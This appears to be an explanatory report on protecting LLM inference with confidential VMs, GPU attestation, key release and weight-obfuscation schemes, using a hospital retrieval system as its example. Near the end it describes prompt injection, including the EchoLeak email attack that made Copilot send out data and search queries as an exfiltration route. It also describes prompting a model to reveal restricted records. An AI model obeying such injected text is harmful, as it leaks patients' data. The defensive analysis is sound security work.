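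- **The certificates.** Five certificates lead from NVIDIA's root, through the GPU's model and the unit that provisioned it, to the device and its attestation key. The verifier uses its own copy of the root certificate, in case someone has tampered with the driver's copy, and asks an NVIDIA service whether any certificate has been revoked.
- **The measurements.** The report has room for 64 records, each with a hash of some firmware or configuration. The verifier reads the driver and firmware versions from the report, downloads NVIDIA's signed lists of expected values for those versions, and compares them.

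If everything matches, software in the CVM can set the GPU to "ready", and the GPU will then run the hospital's programs. The hospital should also set minimum versions, because an old driver with a known flaw would match the list for its own version and pass, unless NVIDIA had revoked that list.

This check depends on NVIDIA's services as well as its hardware. A hospital that runs its system offline has to download the lists in advance, according to NVIDIA's guide to reference implementations.

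According to NVIDIA, the check normally happens once, at startup. The host could later replace the GPU, but that wouldn't help the host read the prompts, because the new GPU would not have the session keys and the old one erases its keys and protected memory when it resets.

### Tying the GPU to the virtual machine

The hospital now has two signed reports, one from AMD's processor about the CVM and one from NVIDIA's GPU about itself. Neither report identifies the other device, so if the hospital collected them separately, a malicious host could pair a genuine CVM report with a genuine report from a GPU in another building.

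The verifier inside the CVM usually links the two. The hospital checks the CVM's measurement to confirm which verifier is running, then relies on that verifier to check the GPU. This works only if the verifier is among the files the measurement covers. Otherwise, a host could replace it with a program that approves any GPU, defeating the check without forging anything.

The hospital can also ask for evidence that it can inspect itself. The guest can put the hash of a longer document in the CVM's report data, as Asad and colleagues describe. That document could include the GPU's report, the connection's public key and the hospital's random number. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) uses this approach on Intel processors, placing the GPU's report and other details in the equivalent field. NVIDIA also runs a remote attestation service that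 checks GPU and CPU evidence together.

Combining the reports shows that software in the CVM submitted this GPU report, but the hospital also needs to know that the same GPU will receive its prompts. That depends on the driver having authenticated the GPU when the two agreed on their keys, and on the verifier having requested the report over that connection. The driver and verifier are both software in the CVM, and Gu and colleagues conclude that any compromise of the CVM undermines the protection of the GPU. An attacker who could forge the CVM's report could also deceive the hospital by pairing the forgery with a genuine GPU report from another machine.

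### An outside examination of the H100

NVIDIA's documents describe what the design should do. In a study presented at MLSys 2026, Gu and colleagues at IBM Research and Ohio State University tested how much of this they could confirm. Their server had two AMD EPYC processors with SEV-SNP and eight H100 GPUs, one of which they assigned to a CVM.

Researchers modified the public part of NVIDIA's driver code to record what the driver sent to the GPU and which keys it used. They couldn't modify the closed parts of CUDA, so they replaced the OpenSSL encryption library that CUDA calls with a version that logged each request. They also couldn't observe the GPU's internal firmware directly, so they inferred what it did from these records and compared their conclusions with NVIDIA's patents.

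In a test of the firewall, researchers acting as a curious host read the GPU's entire 16-megabyte register space in steps of 4 bytes, a little over 4 million reads. With confidential mode off, 7.94% of the reads, or roughly 333,000, returned a nonzero value. With it on, 1,042 reads did, about 0.02%, and 99.78% returned zero.

This is good evidence that the firewall does most of what NVIDIA claims, but it doesn't prove that the remaining 1,042 registers are harmless. NVIDIA doesn't document the registers, and the researchers, who couldn't tell what most of the 1,042 were for, asked NVIDIA to explain them. The scan only read the registers, so it doesn't show which ones a host could still write to.

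The researchers then followed the data between the CVM and the GPU and found six paths:

| Path | What it carries | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Commands to the GPU System Processor | Instructions for managing the GPU, and its replies | The contents are encrypted, but the queue's headers and pointers are readable and the host can change them |
| Memory transfers through the same processor | Data that the driver reads from or writes to protected memory | The contents are encrypted, but the time taken depends on the size |
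| Memory faults | Reports of invalid memory accesses | The reports are encrypted, but the host can see when a new one arrives |
| Unified memory | Commands that move pages between the CVM and the GPU | The main commands are encrypted, but the queue used to set up the system is exposed |
| Memory scrubbing | Commands to erase memory before reuse | The commands are signed but readable, and the host can alter the signals that report completion |
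| CUDA | Prompts, weights, programs and their settings | Unknown, because the code is closed |

The command queue is the clearest leak. The driver and the GPU System Processor, which manages the GPU, exchange messages through shared memory. Each message has an encrypted body and a plaintext header. A table in the same memory lists the address of every message, and its first entry is the table's own address. A host can therefore find the table by scanning memory for a page that begins with its own address. When a message takes up more than one queue slot, its length alone can reveal the command type with high accuracy.

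The host can also change the pointers that mark which message comes next. Gu and colleagues warn that this might let it repeat, reorder or omit commands, though it couldn't forge the encrypted contents. They don't demonstrate an attack that recovers a prompt or changes a model's answer this way. The host certainly gains a record of how the driver is managing the GPU, but exposing that record is much less serious than exposing the prompt.

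The timing leak is also small. Gu and colleagues recorded 4,394 transfers over the life of one CVM. Transfers of 8 to 256 bytes took about the same time, while those of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer, so a host watching the queue could distinguish large transfers from small ones. These were the driver's own transfers, and bulk data such as prompts should travel through the copy engines. The researchers recommend encrypting the headers and either making the transfers take constant time or adding random delays.

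The last row matters most to the hospital, because the path that carries its prompts is the one the researchers couldn't inspect. They saw CUDA fetch the right keys, but they call their account of how it uses them "reasoned speculation". In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) copied 8.25 gibibytes from a GPU to a CVM and recorded calls to OpenSSL that decrypted 8.44 gibibytes, which strongly suggests that bulk data coming back from the GPU is encrypted. However, they were studying performance and didn't audit security, and their measurement doesn't cover the smaller structures that tell the GPU which program to run and with what settings.

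Gu and colleagues reported all their findings to NVIDIA's security team. They don't report a reply from NVIDIA or a fix for the leaks, but they note that newer drivers have separate keys for memory scrubbing, whereas an earlier version reused a key from another channel. They tested driver versions 550 and 570, so a hospital with a newer driver can't tell from their results whether each leak remains.

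### From Hopper to Blackwell

A large model may not fit in one GPU's memory, which is 80 gigabytes on the H100. NVIDIA's first confidential computing software for the H100 allowed only one GPU per CVM. When several GPUs share a model, they constantly exchange intermediate results over NVLink, NVIDIA's fast connection between GPUs. These results can reveal the prompt, as the attack on a Llama 3 model's internal states showed.

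| | Hopper (H100, H200) | Blackwell (B200, B300) |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs in one CVM | One, or all eight in Protected PCIe mode | Up to eight |
| Traffic between GPUs | Not encrypted | Encrypted |
| Traffic between CVM and GPU | Encrypted copies through a staging buffer | The same, with direct access planned |

Protected PCIe, which NVIDIA added to Hopper later, gives one CVM all eight GPUs in a server and the four switches that connect them. According to NVIDIA, the hospital can verify both the GPUs and the switches. To preserve speed, NVIDIA left the NVLink connections between the GPUs unencrypted in this mode. No other customer uses those GPUs or switches at the same time, so the risk comes mainly from someone who can tap the connections inside the server. A hospital might accept that risk if its concern is remote intruders, but it probably shouldn't if it is worried about the cloud company's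 own technicians.

Blackwell has dedicated hardware that encrypts NVLink traffic at close to full speed, but software support came after the hardware. In *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, a customer found that NVLink didn't appear in a CVM with eight GPUs, and an NVIDIA representative replied that a future release would support it. A customer later confirmed that it worked on eight B200s with driver version 590. Asad and Grunseid then used it in their tests, where confidential mode reduced throughput by only a few percent when they configured the software well. In this mode, the switches still can't send the same data to several GPUs at once, so programs that rely on this feature need another method.

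A hospital also can't assume that every Blackwell product supports several GPUs. NVIDIA's *Supported Platforms*, which covers its design for confidential containers, lists the RTX Pro 6000 for single-GPU use only. That design also requires all the GPUs on a host to belong to one confidential virtual machine, so the hospital would have to rent the whole server even if its model needed only two of the eight GPUs.

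The other planned change would remove the staging buffer. Under the TDISP standard, the processor and the GPU would establish a trusted connection, and the GPU could then read and write the CVM's private memory directly. Hardware at each end would encrypt the PCIe link. AMD supports this through its Trusted I/O feature, which keeps a protected table of the devices each guest has accepted. The CVM would no longer have to encrypt each copy in software, so programmers would have fewer chances to accidentally leave data in plaintext, as happened with the command headers. A trusted component on the processor's side would also check the GPU's identity and pass the evidence to the CVM, which binds the GPU to the CVM more firmly than a verifier can on its own.

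The drawback of direct access is that the CVM has to trust the GPU more. A faulty or compromised GPU could reach other private memory, including patient records that the hospital never meant to send to the model, whereas a staging buffer limits it to the data the CVM sends.

Direct access was not yet in general use in the most recent tests. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe it as an option for systems with a compatible processor, GPU, firmware and driver, but elsewhere in the paper they describe it as a future feature. Gu and colleagues found that NVIDIA's notes for driver 590 still listed only staging buffers for both generations. Linux gained its first support for the encrypted link in February 2026. In June 2026, Asad and Grunseid's B200s, with driver 595 and Intel processors, still used staging buffers.

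### Larger systems and AMD's accelerators

NVIDIA's next platform, Vera Rubin NVL72, extends the protected area from one server to a whole rack. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* describes a single security domain of 72 GPUs, 36 processors and the connections between them. The processors are NVIDIA's own Vera chips, so a hospital using this system would not need to trust AMD or Intel, but would rely on NVIDIA alone for the processors, the GPUs and both attestation reports.

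AMD also makes AI accelerators, called Instinct. *Nvidia Rubin's rack-scale encryption signals a turning point for enterprise AI security*, a trade-press article, contrasts NVIDIA's approach with AMD's Helios rack, where it says AMD has prioritised open standards. It doesn't establish whether AMD's accelerators have a confidential mode. An EPYC processor with SEV-SNP doesn't give the accelerator one, because its memory encryption stops at the processor. Before sending patient records to an AMD accelerator, the hospital would need AMD's documentation to show that the device blocks the host from accessing its memory, encrypts its link to the CVM and signs a report that the hospital can check.

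## What a pipeline built on attestation protects

With a confidential virtual machine (CVM) and a GPU in confidential mode, the hospital can rebuild its retrieval system so that patient records are readable only inside hardware it has checked. The cloud operator starts a machine that holds programs but no records, and the hospital hands over the keys only after checking it.

### An image the hospital can recognise

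The hospital's engineers put every program that handles plaintext into one disk image: the text extractor, embedding model, vector database, reranker and inference server, along with the code that decides which patients' records each doctor may see. A second team rebuilds the image from the same source code. If the two images are identical, the hospital records their measurement as its approved value.

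Anything the machine loads from outside the image is a danger, because the measurement doesn't cover it. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes two such gaps in Private Processing, Meta's system for running AI features such as message summaries on SEV-SNP machines with NVIDIA GPUs. In one, the system read environment variables, which are settings a program receives at startup, after the hardware took the measurement. A malicious insider at Meta could have used one of these variables to make an approved program load a hostile library, which could have copied every message to a secret server while attestation still succeeded.

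The host also supplied unmeasured tables describing the guest's hardware, which it could have used to present a fake device with access to the guest's private memory. Meta now rejects dangerous settings and verifies the tables at boot. The hospital would likewise have to put its own configuration files in the image or check them as untrusted input.

### Key release

A small service called a key broker holds the hospital's decryption keys and releases them only to machines that pass attestation. The hospital should run the broker on its own premises or in a separate CVM that it has attested, because anyone who controls the broker can decrypt the records.

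When the new machine starts, software inside it checks the GPU, creates a key pair and asks the broker for a random number. Call the public key *pk*, the random number *n* and the GPU's signed report *G*. The machine requests a report from its processor with

report data = SHA-512(*pk* ‖ *n* ‖ *G*)

which exactly fills the 64 bytes available. The broker checks AMD's and NVIDIA's signatures, compares the measurement with the approved value and recomputes the hash. If everything matches, it encrypts the record key with *pk* and sends it. Only the machine that produced the report can decrypt the reply. A machine that fails the check can still run, but it has nothing except ciphertext to work on.

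The broker also has to check firmware versions, which is easy to get wrong. The WhatsApp audit found that WhatsApp took the version from the attestation report, where compromised old firmware could have misstated it, rather than from AMD's certificate for the signing key. The full audit report, Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing*, includes a separate high-severity finding that the machines running the language model didn't verify the GPU's attestation. Trail of Bits reports that Meta has fixed the first problem by checking the version against the certificate. According to the October 2026 revision of Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), a CVM now shuts down if its GPU fails the check.

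The model owner can run a separate broker for the model's weights. Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* describes an arrangement in which the owner puts an encrypted copy of the weights in the customer's storage and keeps the key. The broker releases the key only to an approved version of the serving program, started with approved options, so a customer's developer can't extract the weights by writing another program. The hospital and the model owner must then approve the same software, the hospital to check that it doesn't export records and the owner to check that it doesn't export weights. If the hospital uses an openly published model, it only has to include a hash of the weights in its image.

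Key release is harder on Kubernetes, a widely used system that starts containers (packaged programs) and moves them between machines. A launch measurement covers a whole machine, so two containers on the same machine produce the same attestation, as Confidential AI points out. A broker that checked only this attestation would give the hospital's key to either container. The design in NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* avoids this by giving each pod, a group of containers that run together, its own small virtual machine.

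A Kubernetes administrator may also be able to open a command line inside a CVM. *EnclaveX* addresses this by measuring the running application separately and releasing keys only to it. A hospital that runs one fixed image with no remote login needs neither remedy.

A broker cannot take back a key it has released. If the hospital discovers a flaw in an approved image, it can refuse the next request for the key, but a machine already running keeps its key until it stops. The hospital should therefore restart its machines regularly, and re-encrypt the records under a new key if it finds a serious flaw.

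### From the doctor's browser to the answer

Web services often end their encrypted connections at a load balancer, a machine that distributes requests among servers. *Private Cloud Compute*, Apple's design statement for its own system, warns that a load balancer may log thousands of user requests during a troubleshooting session. So the hospital's connection has to stay encrypted until it is inside the CVM.

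An ordinary web certificate shows only that the server controls a domain name. With attested TLS, the CVM's certificate also includes its attestation report, which is tied to the connection's public key. The client checks the report before sending any data.

The report must also be new. WhatsApp's reports originally contained no random number from the user's phone, so an attacker who broke into one CVM once could have stolen its report and key, then impersonated the service indefinitely from any server. Meta's machines now produce a new key pair and report for each connection, and the report includes a random number from the phone's opening message.

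Ordinary browsers don't perform this check, so the hospital can install a small proxy on its own network that verifies the CVM's attestation and encrypts the doctors' requests to it. The AI company Cohere supplies one with its Model Vault service.

When the doctor asks why Anna Weber stopped warfarin, the proxy encrypts the question and the operator's load balancer forwards the ciphertext. Inside the CVM, the application looks up which records this doctor may see, and the embedding model, database and reranker work on plaintext. The prompt and the answer are encrypted as they travel between the CVM and the GPU. The CVM also encrypts every block of the letters and the index before writing it to the operator's disks. It must also encrypt caches, conversation histories and backups, unless the hospital decides not to keep them.

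The consumer services from Apple and Meta avoid most of the storage problem by keeping nothing between requests. A WhatsApp user's phone resends the conversation with each request. The hospital can't send ten years of letters with every question, so it needs permanent storage, which creates a leak that those services don't have.

### What the host still sees

The host can tell when a doctor asks something and, because encryption hardly changes a message's length, roughly how long the question and answer are. If the system streams an answer one token at a time, the size of each message may reveal the length of each token. Trail of Bits listed the unmasked size of the model's output among its findings on WhatsApp, and Cohere's *Security Model* says that timing, sizes and the choice of model remain visible in Model Vault.

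The length of an answer about warfarin reveals little on its own. Size reveals more when there are only a few possible results, which is why Meta hides the size of traffic to the models that classify users' messages. The usual remedy is to pad every message to one of a few fixed sizes and send the answer in larger pieces, which makes the doctor wait a little longer for the first words.

The storage leak is more serious. A host that can't decrypt any blocks can still record which ones the CVM reads. Suppose a hospital clerk with a legitimate account works with someone at the cloud company. The clerk asks the system about Anna Weber, and the accomplice notes which blocks are read. Whenever the same blocks are read again, the accomplice knows that somebody is probably looking at her file. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (Duddu and He, 2026) makes the general point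 that access patterns can reveal sensitive information about both the query and the data, even when the records are encrypted.

The simplest defence is to stop reading from disk. An embedding of 1,536 numbers at 4 bytes each takes 6,144 bytes, so a million embeddings need about 6.1 gigabytes. A server with a large GPU usually has far more memory than that. The hospital can load the whole index at startup, and probably the text of the chunks too, so that a question causes no disk reads. The host would still see which pages of memory the CVM uses, as it can with any SEV-SNP machine, but that is a coarser signal than disk reads.

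Collections that don't fit can use oblivious RAM, a family of methods that hide which record a program is reading. Typically the program reads several blocks for each one it needs, then re-encrypts them and moves them around, so that repeated requests for one letter don't look alike. Duddu and He go further. In their design, the model reads every record in the same order whatever anyone asks, and keeps notes for each waiting question. For the hospital, this would mean putting ten years of letters through a language model for every round of questions, which seems impractical in a clinic.

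### When the vector database stays outside

A hospital that already pays for a hosted vector database may want to protect only the language model. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026) likewise models a typical system with retrieval services and external storage outside the protected area or only partly inside it.

Storing the embeddings with a database company exposes much of what the confidential virtual machine was meant to protect. The company has the embedding of every chunk and receives the embedding of every question. If it also knows the embedding model, it can try to reconstruct the text of both. It can also see which chunks match each question without monitoring disk access. Encrypting the chunks' text doesn't hide the embeddings or the matches.

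The company, or an intruder in its systems, could also interfere with the results. The CVM can attach an authentication tag to each chunk to detect any change to it. But it can't detect that the database has left out the letter about a bleed, because the results would look the same if the search hadn't found the letter. The hospital could run the database in a second CVM and have the two machines attest each other before they exchange anything. Meta connects the parts of Private Processing this way.

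With everything inside, protection at each stage looks like this:

| Stage | From the host | From the model owner | From other tenants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upload and text extraction | Contents hidden; sizes and times visible | Hidden if the approved code sends nothing out | Hidden, apart from possible cache leaks |
| Stored letters and index | Contents hidden; block reads visible, and old copies can return | Hidden; the model owner has no key to them | Hidden |
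| Question and answer in transit | Contents hidden; sizes and times visible | Hidden | Hidden |
| Embedding, search and reranking | Contents hidden; memory pages in use visible | Hidden if the approved code sends nothing out | Hidden, apart from possible cache leaks |
| Generation on the GPU | Prompt and weights hidden; transfer sizes and times visible | Hidden if the approved code sends nothing out | Hidden; the GPU belongs to one CVM |
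| Logs and monitoring | Visible if the approved code exports them unencrypted | Visible if the approved code sends them to the owner | Hidden |

The cache leaks arise because tenants may share parts of a processor. Trail of Bits noted that tokenizing text might expose some of it through the cache, but rated the finding as informational.

### What isolation cannot fix

A CVM protects documents without checking whether they are true. If someone sends the hospital a forged referral saying that Anna Weber tolerates warfarin well, the system encrypts it, indexes it and may quote it to her doctor. The hospital has to record where each document came from and control who can add documents.

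An attacker can also hide instructions to the model in a document, which is known as prompt injection. Forough and colleagues describe the EchoLeak attack of 2025, in which a single malicious email could make Microsoft's Copilot assistant send out sensitive data without the user doing anything. Attestation wouldn't have helped, because the approved program would have been running throughout.

Meta's features don't share data with anyone else, so a injected instruction normally has nowhere to send a message. The exception is web search. When a user has it on, the model can write a search query that leaves the protected machine in plaintext. Meta shows these queries to the user and allows at most five per prompt, each up to 100 characters, but 500 characters is enough for a name, a date of birth and a diagnosis. The hospital would be safer with a model that can't contact anything outside.

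Excessive permissions are a more ordinary problem. If the application searches all records and relies on the model to withhold what a doctor shouldn't see, the doctor may be able to prompt the model to reveal it. Duddu and He found that models in trusted hardware still leak sensitive inputs through their answers. They trained a model to resist such requests and added a monitor that rewrites suspicious answers. In their tests, this made leaks negligible and reduced performance on other tasks by less than six percentage points. In a hospital, though, it's better to apply the doctor's permissions before the search, so that forbidden letters never reach the prompt.

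Approved code can also leak data through its logs. Meta lets a log message leave the CVM only if it matches a list of permitted patterns. The list is part of the measured image, so nobody can loosen it without changing the measurement. Apple omitted general-purpose logging from its servers. A hospital that copies either approach will find faults harder to diagnose, because its engineers can't just log in to inspect the system.

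The last gap is that the host can put old data back on the disk. SEV-SNP prevents this only for memory. A malicious operator, or an honest one repairing a failed drive, could restore last month's backup of the index. Every block would decrypt correctly, but the letter stopping the warfarin would be missing, and a doctor who has since left might have access again.

To detect this, the hospital needs a record of the latest version in a place the operator can't change, such as the key broker. The usual tool is a hash tree, or Merkle tree. Software hashes each encrypted block, then hashes the results in pairs until one root hash remains. The CVM sends the broker a new root whenever the records change, and at startup it checks that the stored records match the broker's root. With a million blocks, checking one against the root takes about 20 hashes. The hospital's staff also need a procedure for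 approving a genuine restoration, or the protection will lock them out after a disk failure.

### Who can check the systems already in use

Several companies already offer AI services on attested hardware. Apple's Private Cloud Compute and Google's Private AI Compute handle tasks too demanding for a phone. Cohere added confidential computing to Model Vault, its private deployments for companies, in September 2026 (Kerner, 2026, *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*). Apple, Google, Cohere and Meta, which owns WhatsApp, all say they can't read their users' data.

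The hospital could check its own system because it built the image, but a phone's owner can't check a company's servers that way. A software transparency log gives the owner some assurance that the company isn't showing auditors one version while running another. The company enters the measurement of each release in a public record, often built on a hash tree, that it can add to but can't alter unnoticed. The user's device then refuses any server whose measurement isn't in the log. The log leaves lasting evidence if the company releases bad software, though it can't prevent the release.

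| System | Hardware | Who can inspect the software | How a device refuses an unapproved version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple Private Cloud Compute | Apple's own chips; since 2026 also Intel TDX with NVIDIA GPUs | Anyone, as published binaries and some source code | It encrypts requests only to servers whose measurements are in the public log |
| WhatsApp Private Processing | AMD SEV-SNP with NVIDIA GPUs | Eligible researchers, except for models and system prompts | The app requires a valid AMD report and a log signature from Cloudflare |
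| Google Private AI Compute (November 2025) | AMD SEV-SNP with Google's own AI chips | Auditors; the public sees only hashes | It accepts only servers with access to a key that Google's systems control |
| Cohere Model Vault | AMD SEV-SNP or Intel TDX, with NVIDIA GPUs | Anyone, for Cohere's own code, according to Cohere | The customer's proxy requires a match with a signed, published policy |

Apple's system is the most open of the three consumer services. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes tools that let an outsider check the log, download a release and run it on a Mac. Apple can take up to 90 days to publish a release after logging it, so a phone may send data to software that nobody outside Apple has examined.

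Openness doesn't rule out mistakes. Apple paid $150,000 for the flaw described in Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026). *Il reçoit 150 000 dollars pour avoir réussi à hacker Apple* (Belfiore, 2026) reports that Sentry's founder exploited a faulty check at server startup to write files with the highest privileges, then diverted data linked to AI requests to his own machine. Checking a server against the log would presumably not have exposed the flaw, because it was in Apple's own software.

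In June 2026 Apple began extending the service to Google's data centres, where it has to trust other companies' hardware. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, attestation there relies on at least two independent manufacturers for any component that could leak user data, so one manufacturer's stolen signing key should not be enough to deceive a phone. This is stronger than the hospital's design, where a forged AMD report is enough to defeat all the protections. Apple planned to phase in the full set of protections over the summer.

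WhatsApp's log depends more on trust in one outside company. Cloudflare signs each entry, but Meta acknowledges that the log is a simple list without a hash tree, so the public relies on Cloudflare to keep it honestly. The app also rejects old software. Approval for a base image lasts weeks, and the signed list of withdrawn versions expires after 24 hours.

Trail of Bits found 28 problems before launch, eight of them severe. Meta fixed 16 completely and four partly, and left eight minor ones unfixed. Outsiders still had trouble rebuilding the CVM image with the same hash, which limits how much they can prove by inspecting the source code.

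Google's design gives outsiders the least to check. The phone trusts a public key, and Google's internal systems let a server use the matching private key only after checking the server's attestation. *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025), the report of a 100-person-day audit that Google commissioned, concludes that this arrangement protects users well against a rogue employee. Google as an organisation could still expose the data, for example by having those systems approve a modified server. The audit excluded the SEV-SNP platform. In its own *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025), Google said it planned to let outside experts inspect the attestation evidence.

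In all three consumer services, the company that runs the servers also writes the software that checks them, so a dishonest update to the phone could remove the check. WhatsApp lets users export a report of what their phone sent and which attestation it received, which would help a researcher notice this.

Cohere's arrangement is closest to what the hospital needs, because the check runs on the customer's own computers. Cohere's *Remote Attestation* explains that on AMD machines the proxy sends a new random number, examines the processor's evidence itself and uses NVIDIA's service for the GPU. On Intel machines the proxy relies on a short-lived certificate from Intel's attestation service. The proxy compares the result with a policy that Cohere signs and records in a public log called Rekor. Cohere's web app also shows a green shield, but Cohere's *Verifying Your Deployment* warns customers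 not to treat it as proof, because it isn't tied to their own connection.

At launch, Kerner reported that Cohere planned to open its full serving code. Cohere's documentation describes the code as open and reproducible, so a customer can test the claim by rebuilding it. The layer beneath is harder to examine. On AMD machines, Model Vault runs in Microsoft's Azure cloud, and the processor's launch measurement identifies Microsoft's paravisor, which attests to the software Cohere supplies. A hospital using this version would therefore have the cloud provider's code running inside its CVM, although Cohere lists the provider among the parties a customer needn't trust.

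## The case for disguising data in software

If the hospital's provider has no processors or GPUs that support confidential computing, the hospital can disguise its data before sending it. The hospital then doesn't have to trust a chip maker to keep the operator out, and a technician who taps the server's memory gets only disguised data.

Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), at ByteDance and Nanjing University, make the commercial argument in *Towards Privacy-Preserving LLM Inference via Covariant Obfuscation (Technical Report)*. Cloud companies' existing inference clusters mix several generations of GPUs and other accelerators, and many of these have no built-in security, so hardware isolation would mean replacing or refitting them. Operators also want to keep inference programs such as vLLM and SGLang, because they would otherwise have to rebuild many optimisations. Finally, customers will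 notice if answers get worse or arrive more than about 100 milliseconds later.

Lin and colleagues argue that cryptography fails the last test, citing a system that takes about eight minutes to produce one token with a small Llama model. They also reject pairing a TEE on the main processor with older GPUs, because constant transfers between the two interfere with the usual optimisations.

This argument is good for a company with thousands of old accelerators but weaker for a hospital that can choose its provider, since several providers already rent out GPUs with a confidential mode.

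### Words, noise and weights

The simplest disguise replaces words. The hospital's software might change the question about Anna Weber to "Why did we take Maria Keller off aspirin in 2019?" Methods such as SANTEXT choose the replacements at random but favour words with similar meanings. But the answer depends on the drug and the year, and the server can still read every word that the software didn't change.

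A second family adds noise. The client converts the text into embeddings itself and adds random numbers to them before sending them. Differential privacy, a mathematical definition of privacy, gives a way to calibrate the noise. In the version used for text, the probability of any given output may differ between two inputs *x* and *x*′ by a factor of at most

exp(ε · *d*(*x*, *x*′))

where *d* measures how different the inputs are. The number ε is the privacy budget. When it is small, the server can hardly tell similar inputs apart. But the model has to make sense of the same noisy input, so noise that hides the words tends to hide their meaning too.

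The third family transforms the data and the model's weights together, so that the two changes cancel out during the computation. AloePri, the method that Lin and colleagues propose, belongs to this family. They compared it with the other two on Qwen2.5-14B, an openly published model:

| Method | What it changes | Score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | Input tokens recovered by the most successful attack |
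|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | Nothing | 81.95 | All |
| SANTEXT | Words | 51.07 | 62.90% |
| RANTEXT | Words | 37.77 | 56.92% |
| SGT | Embeddings | 30.30 | 98.58% |
| AloePri | Words and weights | 80.61 | 13.51% |

The "attack" on the two word-replacement methods consisted of reading the words that were still there. Lin and colleagues chose the settings for the competing methods and had to write their own version of SGT, whose code isn't public, so the results may overstate AloePri's advantage. Still, only a very unfair test could explain a difference of 30 points or more.

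### Rotations that cancel out

Consider a single step in a language model, which multiplies a row of numbers *x* by a matrix of weights *W*. Suppose the hospital chooses a secret orthogonal matrix *Q*, which is a matrix whose transpose undoes it, so that *QQ*ᵀ is the identity. Multiplying *x* by *Q* rotates or reflects it without changing its length. The hospital gives the server *xQ* instead of *x*, and *Q*ᵀ*W* instead of *W*, and the server multiplies them:

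(*xQ*)(*Q*ᵀ*W*) = *x*(*QQ*ᵀ)*W* = *xW*

For the input *x* = (1, 2) and a single column of weights, (3, 1), the right answer is 1 × 3 + 2 × 1 = 5. If *Q* has the rows (0.6, −0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), the disguised input is (2.2, 0.4) and the disguised weights are (2.6, −1.8). The server computes the right answer, 2.2 × 2.6 − 0.4 × 1.8 = 5.72 − 0.72 = 5, without ever having the original input.

The server does have the 5, and in a real model that number would be part of the next layer's input. The hospital therefore disguises each layer's output as well. It supplies *Q*ᵀ*WR*, where *R* is another secret matrix, so the server gets *xWR*. The next layer's weights begin with *R*ᵀ, which cancels *R*.

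Yukhimchuk, Shulga and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy from Symmetry*, worked this out for an entire transformer, the design behind most language models. Their version, ConjFormer, needs special treatment in three places:

- **Feed-forward layers** apply a function to each number separately, for example one that pushes negative numbers towards zero. A rotation mixes the numbers together, so the function would give the wrong result. Changing their order does no harm, so ConjFormer uses a secret permutation here instead.
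- **Normalisation** rescales each vector, often with a different weight for each position. ConjFormer uses one weight for all positions. The calculation then depends only on the vector's length, which a rotation preserves.
- **Attention** compares tokens by multiplying a query vector *q* by a key vector *k*. If the hospital rotates both with the same matrix *O*, then (*qO*)(*kO*)ᵀ = *qk*ᵀ. The model works as before, but the server sees the true scores and so learns which tokens in the prompt relate to each other.

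In tests on GPT-2 models and a small Llama model, all fine-tuned on medical abstracts, ConjFormer raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by at most 0.4%. The disguise reduced how often the true token was among an attacker's ten best guesses from more than 35% of the time to at most 1.3%.

That result depends on the fine-tuning. A language model has an embedding table with one row of numbers for each token, and rotating a row doesn't change its length. If the client used the public table, an attacker could identify nearly every token from the length of its row alone, so the client has to fine-tune the model and keep the new table private.

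### A secret vocabulary

ConjFormer's client sends vectors and computes the model's first and last steps itself. The hospital could instead send ordinary text if it shuffled the model's vocabulary.

The model uses each token's number to look up a row of the embedding table. Suppose "warfarin" is token 5,000 and the hospital's secret permutation τ turns 5,000 into 81,200, normally the number for "bicycle". The hospital moves warfarin's row to position 81,200 and writes "bicycle" in its prompt. The server looks up row 81,200 and computes with warfarin's embedding. The hospital shuffles the output layer in the same way, so the answer comes back in the same code.

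Shuffling alone doesn't protect an openly published model, because the server can match the rows of the shuffled table to those of the original. *Good-Enough LLM Obfuscation (GELO)* (2026) describes this weakness in STIP, an earlier protocol that relied on a fixed permutation.

### AloePri, from preparation to answer

AloePri, which Lin and colleagues published in March 2026, combines the secret vocabulary with further changes that conceal it. The hospital would first download the model and prepare it on its own computers:

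1. Its software chooses the permutation τ and shuffles the embedding table and output layer.
2. It adds random noise to both, so that their rows no longer match the public ones exactly. At the recommended setting, the noise in the embedding table is as large as the normal variation among the weights.
3. It multiplies the weights by secret key matrices. These work like *Q* in the example but also lengthen each vector, by 256 numbers at the default setting. One key matrix then has infinitely many possible inverses, and different layers can use different ones.
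4. It shuffles the model's attention heads and feed-forward units, along with its experts if it has them. (Some large models consist of many expert subnetworks and use only a few for each token.)

The hospital then uploads the altered model. On a 96-core machine without a GPU, preparation took 3.4 minutes for a model with 14 billion weights and about eight hours for DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus, which has 671 billion.

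When a doctor asks a question, the hospital's software splits the prompt into tokens, replaces each one according to the permutation τ, and sends the resulting nonsense text to the server. The server runs the altered model in vLLM as it would any other model. The hospital's software then reverses the permutation in the reply.

Lin and colleagues call the general method covariant obfuscation. For a model *f* with input *x* and weights θ, it requires that

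*f̃*(φ_X(*x*), φ_Θ(θ)) ≈ φ_Y(*f*(*x*, θ)) and ψ_Y(φ_Y(*y*)) = *y*

Here φ_X, φ_Θ and φ_Y disguise the input, weights and output, *f̃* is the computation on disguised values, and ψ_Y removes the disguise from the output. Disguising the input and weights and then computing must give nearly the same result as computing and then disguising the output, with an average difference below a fixed error bound. In AloePri, φ_X and φ_Y both apply τ, and ψ_Y reverses it.

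The definition lets designers disguise a model one part at a time. If a part with error *e*₁ feeds into a part with error *e*₂, the total error is at most *Me*₁ + *e*₂, where *M* is the largest factor by which the second part can magnify a difference in its input. Over dozens of layers these factors multiply, so the bound is little help in predicting a large model's accuracy, which designers have to measure with tests.

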